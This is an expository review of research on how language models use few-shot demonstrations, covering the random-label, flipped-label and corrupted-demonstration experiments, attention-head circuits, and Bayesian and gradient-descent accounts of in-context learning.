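# Few-shot prompting results that still lack a mechanistic explanation

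## Few-shot prompts and what counts as a mechanistic explanation

Few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, means putting solved examples of a task in a language model's prompt to get it to do that task. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Each solved example, called a demonstration, consists of an input and its label. The query, an input with no label, follows the demonstrations, and whatever the model writes next is its answer. The method became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020, and people now use it for many tasks, including translation, question answering and arithmetic. Researchers still disagree about what a model does with the demonstrations, and some of their experimental results are hard to reconcile.

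Film reviews make a convenient example. This prompt has four demonstrations and a query:

```
The acting was wonderful -> positive
I left before the end -> negative
A warm and funny film -> positive
The plot made no sense -> negative
I would happily watch it again ->
```

A model that does the task continues with "positive". The label space is the set of possible answers shown in the demonstrations, here "positive" and "negative". Many few-shot prompting experiments change the labels but leave the sentences as they are.

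| Input | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was wonderful | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| I left before the end | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| A warm and funny film | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| The plot made no sense | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| Answer to the query that counts as right | positive | positive | negative | foo |

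Random labels are drawn by chance from the label space, so they carry no information about the sentences (in the table, two happen to be right and two wrong), yet models often stay accurate. When the labels are flipped, small models still answer by the ordinary meaning of the words, while large ones follow the demonstrations. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives this summary of experiments that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2023. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", which have nothing to do with films, even models with three to four billion weights can infer from the prompt which label goes with which kind of sentence.

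Two more changes, reordering the demonstrations and reformatting the prompt, leave every sentence with its correct label. Putting both positive demonstrations first, for instance, makes "negative" the last label before the query. Gao and Gao found that reordering did not change the average score but did change the scores of many individual prompts. Reformatting, such as writing "Review:" before each sentence and replacing the arrow with "Sentiment:", can also change the answer, although a human reader would see the same task.

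The results for random and unrelated labels are hard to explain together. If accuracy barely drops with random labels, the model seems to get the task and the label space from the demonstrations and make little use of which input had which label, which is task recognition. But when the labels are unrelated words like "foo" and "bar", the model can't do better than chance unless it uses the pairing of inputs and labels, which is task learning. A mechanism that covers both results has to explain how the pairing affects the answer and why it does so little harm when the pairing is random.

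### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes one number, a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

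$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For two candidate labels, the useful score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other, measured in nats. When each label is a single token, the softmax denominator cancels and the margin equals the difference between the two logits. A margin of zero means the model has no preference, and a margin of 2 nats means it gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other. Accuracy is a coarser measure, because a change to the prompt can halve every margin without changing any answer.

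At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer adds to it. The additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and from feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which work on one position at a time. At the last arrow of the film prompt the final vector is therefore a sum,

$$x = e + \sum_i a_i + \sum_l m_l,$$

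with $e$ for the starting vector, $a_i$ for the output of head $i$ and $m_l$ for the output of the MLP in layer $l$. Apart from one rescaling at the end, the logits are a linear function of $x$, so the margin too splits into one contribution per component. Gao and Gao carried out this bookkeeping in two models and recovered the models' own margins with a mean error of just under 0.05 nats. It has a limit that matters later: the sum credits whichever component wrote to the answer last, which need not be where the information came from.

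An attention head computes a query vector $q$ from the residual stream at the current position (this is different from the query that ends the prompt). It also computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector from each position $j$ up to and including the current one. The score $\ell_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ measures how well the query matches each key, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A softmax over positions turns the scores into weights. The head averages the values using these weights, transforms the result, and adds it to the residual stream. Suppose a head at the last arrow gives both "positive" tokens a score of 2, both "negative" tokens a score of 0, and every other position a score so low that its weight is negligible. It then puts 88 per cent of its attention on the two "positive" tokens. The weights always sum to one, even when no key matches the query well, and in that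 case many heads put their attention on the first token of the prompt.

Attention is also the only way for information to move between positions, so attention heads must have carried any information about the labels that is present at the last arrow. Since a label token such as "foo" contains nothing about the sentence before it, a model that answers correctly with unrelated labels must somewhere use attention to connect each label to its sentence.

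The best-known heads that do something like this are induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined them by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. Given A B … A, it makes B more likely. In the small models where they first analyzed the circuit, two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head copies information about the previous token into each position, and the later head uses that information to locate the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Literal copying would not solve the film prompt, because a head that attends to what followed earlier arrows has two cases of "positive" and two of "negative", so it promotes both labels without choosing between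 them. For this reason, the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues is about a fuzzier version, which matches similar things rather than identical ones. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as mainly correlational for large models.

To build a function vector, researchers run a model on prompts with demonstrations and combine the outputs of a few attention heads into one vector. Adding that vector to the residual stream of a prompt without demonstrations makes the model do the demonstrated task. Eric Todd and colleagues described such vectors in 2023. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used known function vectors to check that his instruments could detect a state that carries over from prompt to prompt.

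Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it. In an ablation, they replace its output with a neutral value, either zero or its average over many prompts, and measure what the model loses. In activation patching, they replace its output with the one it produced on a different prompt. For example, the film prompt can be paired with a second prompt that changes one word of the query, making it "I would never watch it again", so that the right answer becomes "negative". The experimenter runs the second prompt and stores the output of one head at the last arrow, then runs the film prompt with that stored output in place of the head's own and measures the margin for "positive". If the margin is +1.5 nats for the film prompt and −1.5 for the second prompt, and the patch lowers the film prompt's margin to +0.9, the head carried a fifth of the difference. Because the prompts differ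 in only one word, the experimenter knows what kind of information the patch moved, which an ablation does not reveal.

### Three kinds of explanation

People who say they have explained in-context learning may mean very different things. A description of behaviour states a regularity in a model's inputs and outputs, such as "large models follow flipped labels". It can be precise and useful, and outsiders can seldom get more from a model whose weights are secret. But many different internal mechanisms would produce the same regularity, and the description gives no reason to expect the regularity to hold for a new kind of prompt.

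A theory of the function computed goes a step further and names the rule that takes demonstrations and query to an answer. On the Bayesian view, pretraining leaves the model with a stock of tasks, and the demonstrations serve as evidence about which one is in play:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t P(\text{answer} \mid \text{query}, t)\, P(t \mid \text{demonstrations}),$$

where $t$ runs over the tasks. Random labels need not hurt much here, as long as the sentences and the label space are enough to single out sentiment. The rival view is that the layers of the transformer carry out a learning algorithm on the demonstrations. In the simplest case, linear regression, a prediction is $w \cdot x$ and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is

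$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i.$$

Attention can implement steps of this sort. Random labels are harder to explain on this view, because a learner that fitted them with no prior knowledge would end up guessing. Its defenders therefore have to assume that the model already encodes the ordinary meanings of the label words before the first step. Neither rule describes attention heads, and each could be true of networks with very different wiring.

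In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found both families of theory incomplete. They wrote that theories of task inference cover learning from demonstrations but not from other feedback in the prompt, and that some assume data much simpler than natural language. They found overwhelming evidence for learned optimisation in controlled experiments on simple supervised tasks, but it was unclear whether training on ordinary text produces the same thing. Even for linear regression, researchers disagreed about which algorithm the transformer runs. They put the whole topic under the heading "In-Context Learning (ICL) Is Black-Box" and counted it as a safety problem, because developers can hardly predict how a prompt will change a deployed model without knowing how in-context learning works. They thought the 2024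 tools for interpretability, the study of a model's internals, could not produce a general account. But they suggested that case studies with a restricted task and prompt might explain particular oddities, such as why models of different sizes treat false information in the prompt differently, which is roughly the flipped-label result.

A mechanistic explanation is a causal account of a model's components. It covers which heads and MLPs take part, what each one reads and writes, and how the result passes from one to the next until it reaches the logits. Gao and Gao separate the question of what function in-context learning implements from their own question of which heads carry out which step. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, trace the distinction between what a system computes and how it does so to work by David Marr and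 Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s. They add that "this head mediates the behaviour" is a causal claim, and that decoding information from a head does not establish it. The two levels can inform each other. For example, if the heads turn out to look up labels in the prompt and nothing in them resembles a gradient step, that would count against the gradient-descent theory for that task.

### Tests for a causal account

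A circuit is the set of components and connections that supposedly do a task. Circuits are easy to propose, so the minimum requirement is *necessity*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as the behaviour disappearing when the component is removed. In practice the behaviour often only weakens, and removing a single head may do nothing because others do the same job, so experimenters remove sets of heads together. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict version of the test, in which the score of what remains after removing the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's score. A component can also matter without doing the computation in question, for example by keeping track of the general context, and Quirke reports heads that passed the removal test without carrying that computation.

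The parts should also be sufficient on their own. To test this, the experimenter keeps the circuit, replaces everything else with neutral values, and compares the result with the intact model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls a circuit faithful when the gap is small. A necessary head may not be sufficient, since the task can require many other parts too. And a circuit that can do the task alone may not be necessary, because the intact model may also use a second route.

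Neither result means much without random controls, because removing any twenty heads may hurt a model, and some of the hundreds of heads searched will look important by luck. Gao and Gao compare each named set with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and each direction they add to the residual stream with a random one of the same length. Shi and colleagues made the comparison a formal test. They drew 100 random circuits and tested, at the 5 per cent significance level, whether the candidate was more faithful than at least 90 per cent of them. They also tested whether every connection in a circuit was needed. The induction circuit, from a small transformer, did best of the four circuits they took from trained models, passing two of their three strictest tests.

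The last requirement is that an explanation predict new results. Heads that a researcher picked because they mattered on one batch of prompts will tend to look good on that batch, so a fair test uses new prompts. A quantitative explanation can also predict results under a condition that wasn't used to fit it. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for how much attention certain heads pay to matching labels, using prompts with twelve demonstrations, and then predicted that attention for prompts in which each label appears once. The median error was 0.07 in one model and 0.04 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the formula failed on longer prompts.

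An explanation that passes all of these tests is still open to doubt. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention supports a claim only about the prompts it was run on. Other circuits might also fit the same results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) objects to treating a good faithfulness score as proof without stating the assumptions under which the score would single out one cause. One such assumption is that the behaviour depends on the direction the experimenter patches.

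The variants of the film prompt are good test cases for accounts of few-shot prompting. An account developed on the labels "foo" and "bar" should predict, before anyone runs the model, what the same heads will do when the labels are "positive" and "negative" in random order.

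## Random labels, and when correct labels matter

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) investigated which parts of a few-shot prompt raise a model's score. They started with the pairing of inputs and labels, which ordinary supervised training requires. For every query, they compared three prompts: the query alone, the query after 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, and the query after the same 16 inputs with random labels.

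They tested six models: GPT-2 Large and MetaICL with 774 million weights each, GPT-J with 6 billion, two fairseq models with 6.7 and 13 billion, and GPT-3 with 175 billion. MetaICL is GPT-2 Large further trained on a collection of tasks laid out as few-shot prompts. They used each model with two methods, direct and channel. In the direct method, the experimenter compares the probabilities of the candidate labels after the query, as with the film prompt. In the channel method, the label comes before the sentence, and the experimenter picks the label that makes the query sentence most probable.

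The 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, covered tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech and question answering. Min and colleagues repeated each test with five random sets of demonstrations, but limited resources restricted them to six datasets and three sets of demonstrations for GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model. They scored multiple choice by accuracy and classification by macro-F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered nearly every model's score by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and MetaICL's score dropped by less than one point.

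On nine of the datasets, they also made every label wrong. In multiple choice, MetaICL kept all of the improvement from demonstrations and GPT-J kept 97 per cent. In classification, MetaICL kept 92 per cent, while GPT-J lost nearly 10 points but still beat its score without demonstrations.

Changing the input sentences or the label words lowered scores more than randomizing the labels did. Replacing the inputs with sentences of similar length from a news corpus lowered the scores of GPT-J (with both the direct and channel methods) and MetaICL (with the channel method) by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words such as "unanimity" and "wave" lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the proper label space, and the channel models' scores by 0 to 2 points. These words were assigned to inputs at random, so they carried no information,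 unlike "foo" and "bar" when each consistently replaces one label. Prompts with only the inputs or only the labels did about as badly as no demonstrations at all, or worse.

Min and colleagues concluded that a model has already learned in pretraining that a glowing review goes with "positive". They argued that the demonstrations bring out this knowledge by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. If learning means picking up from the prompt which labels go with which inputs, they wrote, language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". If so, the computation inside the model would be fairly simple. Attention heads would have to carry the possible labels and the content of the query to the last position, but they would not need to carry information about which label was paired with which sentence.

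### Low scores and misleading averages

A model that already performs at chance can't get much worse when the labels in its demonstrations are randomized. Min and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, with the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model were not significantly better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels. The larger fairseq model, used as a channel model, did better with no demonstrations than with correctly labeled ones. They rightly gave these models less weight in the rest of their analysis. The classification result therefore depends largely on MetaICL, the channel method, and GPT-3, which was tested on only three classification datasets. They also suggest that MetaICL's extra training may have taught it to disregard the pairing of inputs and labels.

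Averages can also hide large losses on individual datasets. In the most extreme case, random labels lowered GPT-J's performance by nearly 14 points on a dataset of sentences from financial news. If a model lost 14 points on one dataset and one point on each of 15 others, its average loss would be 1.8 points, which seems small but doesn't match the loss on any of the 16 datasets.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, therefore looked at datasets one by one. They ran GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, with the direct method, accuracy as the score, and again 16 demonstrations and five random sets. For each dataset they varied the percentage of correct labels, $s$, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy $y$:

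$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures how sensitive a model is to label correctness. Over all datasets it was 0.309, so a model would lose about 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On single datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, which was for a hate speech dataset. Where sensitivity was under 0.1, the model could barely do the task in the first place.

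With two labels, though, making every label wrong amounts to flipping them, and flipped labels are consistent evidence for the opposite answer. A steep slope may partly reflect that evidence. A second measure of theirs uses random labels and compares the loss with the whole benefit of demonstrations:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}.$$

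The ground-truth label effect ratio is the share of the benefit from correctly labelled demonstrations that is lost when the labels are random, limited to values between 0 and 1. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, GPT-NeoX scored 74.5 per cent without demonstrations, 88.3 with correct labels and 84.9 with random ones. The ratio is about 0.25, so about three quarters of the benefit survived. GPT-J scored 75.5, 90.3 and 53.6 on the same dataset. Random labels wiped out the benefit and left GPT-J well below its score without demonstrations, so its raw ratio is about 2.5, which would be capped at 1.

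Among the further conditions that Yoo and colleagues report is one in which they shuffled the correct labels among the 16 inputs. Shuffling breaks the pairing and keeps the number of times that each label appears. Uniform random labels break the pairing too, but on an unbalanced dataset they also change the counts. Here are GPT-J's accuracies on seven datasets, in per cent:

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
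|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 75 | 90 | 64 | 54 |
| Financial PhraseBank (financial news) | 30 | 71 | 45 | 20 |
| TREC (types of question) | 22 | 49 | 30 | 28 |
| CB (does one text imply another?) | 18 | 53 | 51 | 21 |
| ETHOS race (hate speech) | 32 | 78 | 78 | 55 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 53 | 54 | 54 | 51 |
| Medical question pairs (paraphrase) | 50 | 51 | 51 | 50 |

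On SST-2 and Financial PhraseBank, GPT-J lost about 26 points from shuffling the labels alone, so the pairing of inputs with labels mattered there. On CB, it lost 32 points with random labels but only 2 with shuffled ones, so nearly all of the loss came from changed label counts. On ETHOS race, its macro-F1 with correct labels was 43.87, exactly the score of a model that gives the most common label to every query, so its 23-point loss of accuracy with random labels can't be evidence that it had been using the pairing. The last two datasets show the floor effect, since a coin toss would score 50 per cent.

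To address the problem with label counts, Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in demonstrations for unbalanced datasets. Sensitivity went down but still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX. They also found that sensitivity fell with the channel method, with prompts that describe the task in words, and with a correction for the model's built-in preference for some labels, and that it rose with more demonstrations. Min and colleagues' small average holds for their settings, but other reasonable settings give a much larger one.

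### Looking at probabilities

Accuracy can also stay the same when a model becomes much less confident in the correct labels. On a two-label task, the probability of the correct label can fall from 0.95 to 0.60, a loss of 0.46 nats in log-probability, without changing any answer.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test with this finer measure. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models of up to 70 billion parameters on nine classification tasks. A transformer makes predictions throughout its prompt, including for the demonstrations' labels, so they could use a single run to measure performance after each number of demonstrations, from zero up to a full prompt. They averaged over 500 random sets of demonstrations and drew the random labels from the task's training set, which roughly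 preserves the label frequencies and removes the main confound in the CB result.

With a full prompt, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the correct label in almost every case where the model could do the task. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, the drop was 0.51 on SST-2, 0.57 on Financial PhraseBank and 0.80 on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. If these are natural logarithms, a drop of 0.51 cuts the typical probability of the correct label by about 40 per cent. There was some drop for this model on all nine tasks, though it was only 0.04 on one of the paraphrase tasks. For the smallest LLaMA-2 model, the drop was 0.42 on SST-2 and between 0.02 and 0.03 on the four paraphrase and implication tasks, where small models did little or no better than guessing.

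Accuracy was often a poor measure of the effect of random labels. On SST-2, the predicted probabilities of all the Falcon models got worse, but only the 40-billion-parameter model lost much accuracy. The LLaMA models lost accuracy more often, sometimes falling close to chance. The small Falcon models' predictions sometimes improved with more random-label demonstrations, which partly supports Min and colleagues. Kossen and colleagues attribute this improvement to the models recognising the task. Even so, correct labels helped these models considerably more than random ones did.

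They give four reasons why the earlier study found so little effect: it didn't measure probabilities, it used 16 demonstrations although the effect grows with more, it included only one model above 20 billion weights, and performance on some of its tasks may have been close to guessing. The reason based on model size is the least secure. Kossen and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive, but Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity levelled off at around 6 billion weights. On SST-2, their 20-billion-weight model lost 3 points while the 6-billion one lost 37. Neither figure is very precise, because they used only five sets of demonstrations and results varied widely between them.

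Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They gave models private messages between two of the researchers and asked who had written each one. A model may have learned in pretraining what identifying an author involves, but only the labelled messages in the prompt show which style belongs to whom. All but one of the models they tested did better than guessing. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models don't learn correspondences between inputs and labels from the prompt, at least for this kind of task.

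### Demonstrations that resemble the query

The studies so far chose demonstrations at random, but in practice people often pick labelled examples close to the query. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, compared this strategy with others in 15 models of up to 30 billion weights. They used a separate model to turn every text into a vector, then took the 16 texts nearest each query as demonstrations. This strategy worked better than the others they tried. With similar demonstrations, a GPT-2 model of 124 million weights scored higher on average in classification than GPT-NeoX did with random ones.

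If the pairing of texts and labels hardly matters, similar texts with random labels should work almost as well as similar texts with correct ones. Margatina and colleagues found that random labels significantly reduced performance on almost all the datasets they used for this test. RTE was an exception, and it is also one of the datasets on which Yoo and colleagues' models barely beat guessing.

The model may find the demonstrations most like the query and copy their labels, or it may simply favour the most common label in the prompt. Both would give the same result, because the neighbours of a positive review are mostly positive. Random labels remove both the pairing of reviews with labels and this imbalance, so they can't separate the two explanations. Shuffling the correct labels among the 16 neighbours would break the pairing but keep the imbalance, which would show how much the model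 gains from label frequency alone.

### When only the prompt contains the rule

In sentiment tasks a model can fall back on what "positive" means. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose two tasks that leave it nothing to fall back on. In one, the question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which:

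```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 = ?
```

Three of these demonstrations fit addition, and the corrupted one, about 7 and 2, fits subtraction. In the other task, the demonstrations translate invented words into colours and objects, and the corrupted one gives a wrong colour. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, and the 3B and 8B versions of Llama 3, and they could reason in writing before answering. Without demonstrations, they got about a third of the arithmetic questions right, which is chance level, and at most 8 per cent of the invented words. With clean demonstrations, Qwen3-4B was almost perfect, and the others mostly scored between 80 and 95 per cent.

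One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 in the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. The drop also depended on where the corrupted demonstration appeared in the prompt. The errors in the arithmetic task show that the models were using the content of individual demonstrations. When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operator in 81 per cent of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent for the 3-billion-weight Llama.

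Jiao and colleagues then looked for the conflict inside the models. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the residual stream, to detect whether a given operator appeared in the demonstrations. With one corrupted demonstration, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operator, most clearly in early and middle layers. This is limited evidence of a conflict, because they had trained the probes on prompts in which as few as one in four demonstrations used the operator. A working probe should therefore detect the operator in a single corrupted demonstration. The result also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probes detect.

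They also asked the model to name the operator and used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream of an earlier layer to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. The model showed almost no preference between operators until the late layers. In their main example, with clean demonstrations, the latest layer gave the correct operator a probability of 0.53 and the wrong one almost zero. With one corrupted demonstration, the correct operator got 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. They propose that the conflict arises in the early and middle layers, and that the late layers then fail to resolve it in favour of the operator used in most of the demonstrations.

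For each stage they identified a set of attention heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions in the prompt, and their outputs change a lot when the demonstration at such a position is corrupted. "Susceptible heads" are mostly in late layers, and one corrupted demonstration sharply reduces their support for the correct operator. Ablating these heads improved accuracy to some extent, which shows that they have a causal effect. Removing eight vulnerability heads improved the smaller Llama's accuracy under corruption by 11 per cent, and removing five susceptible heads improved the smallest Qwen3's by 10 per cent, whereas removing random heads made all four models slightly worse. These gains are relative, so a 10 per cent gain on an accuracy of 60 per cent is 6 points. In Qwen3-4B, no removal gained as much as 2 per cent.

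In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the 20 strongest susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, but only 4 of the 20 strongest vulnerability heads were. Some of the late heads may therefore be general. The experiment does not show whether they also handle "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task, because the corrupted demonstration here follows a coherent rival rule, while random labels follow none. For the same reason, it does not replicate the random-label test on newer models. The random-label scores described above all come from models released between 2019 and 2023, and they cannot safely be extrapolated to the much more capable models of 2026.

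### Three internal stories

If a model scores nearly as well with random labels as with correct ones, at least three different internal mechanisms could explain it.

The model may ignore how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. It would then use the demonstrations only for the label space and the layout, and otherwise rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. The losses in log-probability and the results on the authorship task count against this as a general account. It could still be true of particular models and tasks, and MetaICL is a good candidate.

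Or the model may use the pairing of inputs with labels only weakly. Attention heads would bring information about the pairing to the last position, but this would add so little to the margin between labels that losing it would seldom change the answer. Probabilities would fall while accuracy stayed about the same, much as in the Falcon models on SST-2.

The remaining possibility is that the model relies heavily on the pairing, but random labels cancel out because some push it towards the right answer and others away from it. The model then decides most cases by the ordinary meaning of the words. A researcher who saw only the average score could easily mistake this model for one that ignores the demonstrations.

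Measuring the margin separately for each prompt would distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could take one query and 16 demonstrations, keep the sequence of labels fixed, and rearrange the sentences many times to vary how many are correctly labelled. The sequence should stay fixed because the last labels before the query can affect the answer by themselves. Repeating the test with other sequences would average out the effects of sentence order. If the model doesn't use the pairing of sentences and labels, the margin won't depend on how many sentences have their correct label. If it uses the pairing weakly, the margin will rise slightly with that number. If it uses the pairing strongly, the margin will rise steeply, and margins will vary widely across prompts with random labels even if their average looks ordinary. Average log-probability, which Kossen and colleagues measured, is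 worse at separating weak from strong use because it mixes a general fall in the margin with the effect of a few confident mistakes.

Kossen and colleagues point out that a capable model might detect that the labels are random and reproduce that randomness in its answers. Such a model uses the pairing of sentences and labels to estimate how reliable the labels are, and its margin would shrink towards zero whichever answer the random labels favoured. A model that adds up the labels of similar sentences would instead move towards the favoured answer, so the experimenter should record the direction of each change as well as its size.

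Suppose a set of heads carries the pairing to the answer, and the experimenter runs the same prompts with these heads ablated by replacing their outputs with their averages. If the model uses the pairing only weakly, the margin should fall only a little, even when all the labels are correct. If it uses the pairing strongly but the effects of random labels cancel out, the margin should fall a lot with correct labels, while with random labels it should keep about the same average but vary less from prompt to prompt.

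## Recognising the task without using the label pairing

Models given demonstrations with random labels often score well above models given no demonstrations, so part of the benefit must come from something other than the pairing of inputs and labels. What the model must compute to gain this benefit depends on how the experimenter scores its answers. If any token counts as an answer, a model without demonstrations may follow a review with a star rating or another sentence, and demonstrations can help just by making "positive" and "negative" more likely than other words. With the direct method, however, Min and colleagues compared only the candidate labels. Adding the same amount to both labels' logits then has no effect, because the difference between them stays the same, so a prompt with random labels can raise accuracy only by changing that difference. It might help the model distinguish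 positive from negative reviews, or offset a built-in preference for one label word. Most proposed mechanisms explain how label words overtake other words, but they explain changes in the difference between label words less well.

### Inferring the task by Bayes' rule

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) works out the Bayesian view mathematically. In its model of pretraining text, every document has a hidden concept $\theta$, such as the conventions of a short biography, where a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. To predict the next token well, a network has to infer the concept from the text so far. It can do the same with a few-shot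 prompt whose demonstrations share a concept $\theta^*$. Its prediction is then an average of the predictions under each possible concept, weighted by that concept's probability given the prompt.

By Bayes' rule, the weight of each concept is its prior probability times the likelihood of the prompt under it. Dividing by the likelihood under $\theta^*$, which is a constant, gives for $n$ demonstrations

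$$p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\theta)\, e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}.$$

Here $r_n(\theta)$ is the average evidence per demonstration for $\theta$ over $\theta^*$. If it tends to a negative number for every rival concept, the exponentials vanish as $n$ grows and only $\theta^*$ is left.

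The difficulty is that few-shot prompts are odd text. Biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, and such jumps add errors to the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still wins if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

for every rival $\theta$. The left side adds up how much the two concepts differ in their predictions for each of the $k$ tokens of a demonstration, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The right side bounds the errors from the unnatural start of each demonstration and from the separator before it. Since the sum includes the input tokens as well as the label, the inputs are themselves evidence about the task. Even where some concepts are too similar to meet this condition, the expected error falls as the demonstrations get longer.

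The theorem assumes that the labels come from $\theta^*$, so it does not cover random labels, but the same arithmetic can be applied to them. Suppose that under the sentiment task a review gets its correct label with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1, and that under a topic task the words "positive" and "negative" each have a probability of 0.01. A correct label then favours sentiment over topic by 90 to 1, and a wrong label still favours it by 10 to 1. The film prompt with random labels has two correct labels and two wrong ones, so its labels alone favour sentiment by 810,000 to 1.

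The two correct labels together favour ordinary sentiment over flipped sentiment by 81 to 1, and the two wrong ones favour flipped sentiment by the same ratio. This evidence cancels out, so the choice depends on the prior, which favours ordinary sentiment because pretraining text seldom calls a good film negative. A model like this would use the pairing of inputs and labels, but here the pairing would not change its choice.

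A third possibility is that someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. That task gives every label a probability of 0.5, or a log-probability of −0.69. Under the sentiment task, a random label has an average log-probability of $\tfrac12 \ln 0.9 + \tfrac12 \ln 0.1 = -1.20$. Each random label therefore lowers the sentiment task's log-likelihood by about half a nat relative to the coin toss, and 16 of them lower it by about 8 nats, which gives odds of roughly 3,500 to 1 in favour of the coin toss. A Bayesian model stays accurate only if its prior favours the sentiment task by more than that. The gap grows with each demonstration, which fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that random labels do more harm as the number of demonstrations increases. But the theory is flexible enough to fit either a small drop or a large one, given a suitable prior.

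The derivation assumes a network that fits its pretraining text perfectly and works out what that network would output. Xie and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial dataset made to this recipe, and both transformers and LSTMs learned from demonstrations in the prompt. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and, in its standard form, has no attention heads. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, a result they said goes beyond their theory. So even if transformers do weigh tasks in this way, the theory doesn't identify which components do the weighing.

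### Recognition and learning in models of different sizes

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. A model that only recognises the task uses the inputs and the labels as two unpaired collections:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

A model that recognises the task without using the label pairing would give the same answer if someone shuffled the labels among the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues also count the model's use of its pretrained knowledge of the task as recognition, such as when it calls a warm review positive.

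The experiments compared correct labels, random labels and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets. The abstract labels were numbers, letters or symbols, used in prompts whose wording didn't hint at the task. Models associate "0" with negative reviews, so each prompt used a newly drawn assignment of symbols to classes. The models tested were GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and Meta's earlier OPT models (350 million to 66 billion).

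Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations, whereas accuracy with correct labels rose with size. With eight demonstrations and random labels, the smallest GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points and the smallest OPT by about 5. With abstract labels, small models gained nothing from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steeply. The largest GPT-3 and OPT needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with abstract labels as with the correct words, though the largest LLaMA stayed below that level. Pan and colleagues concluded that even small models recognise tasks and that scale adds the ability to learn new ones.

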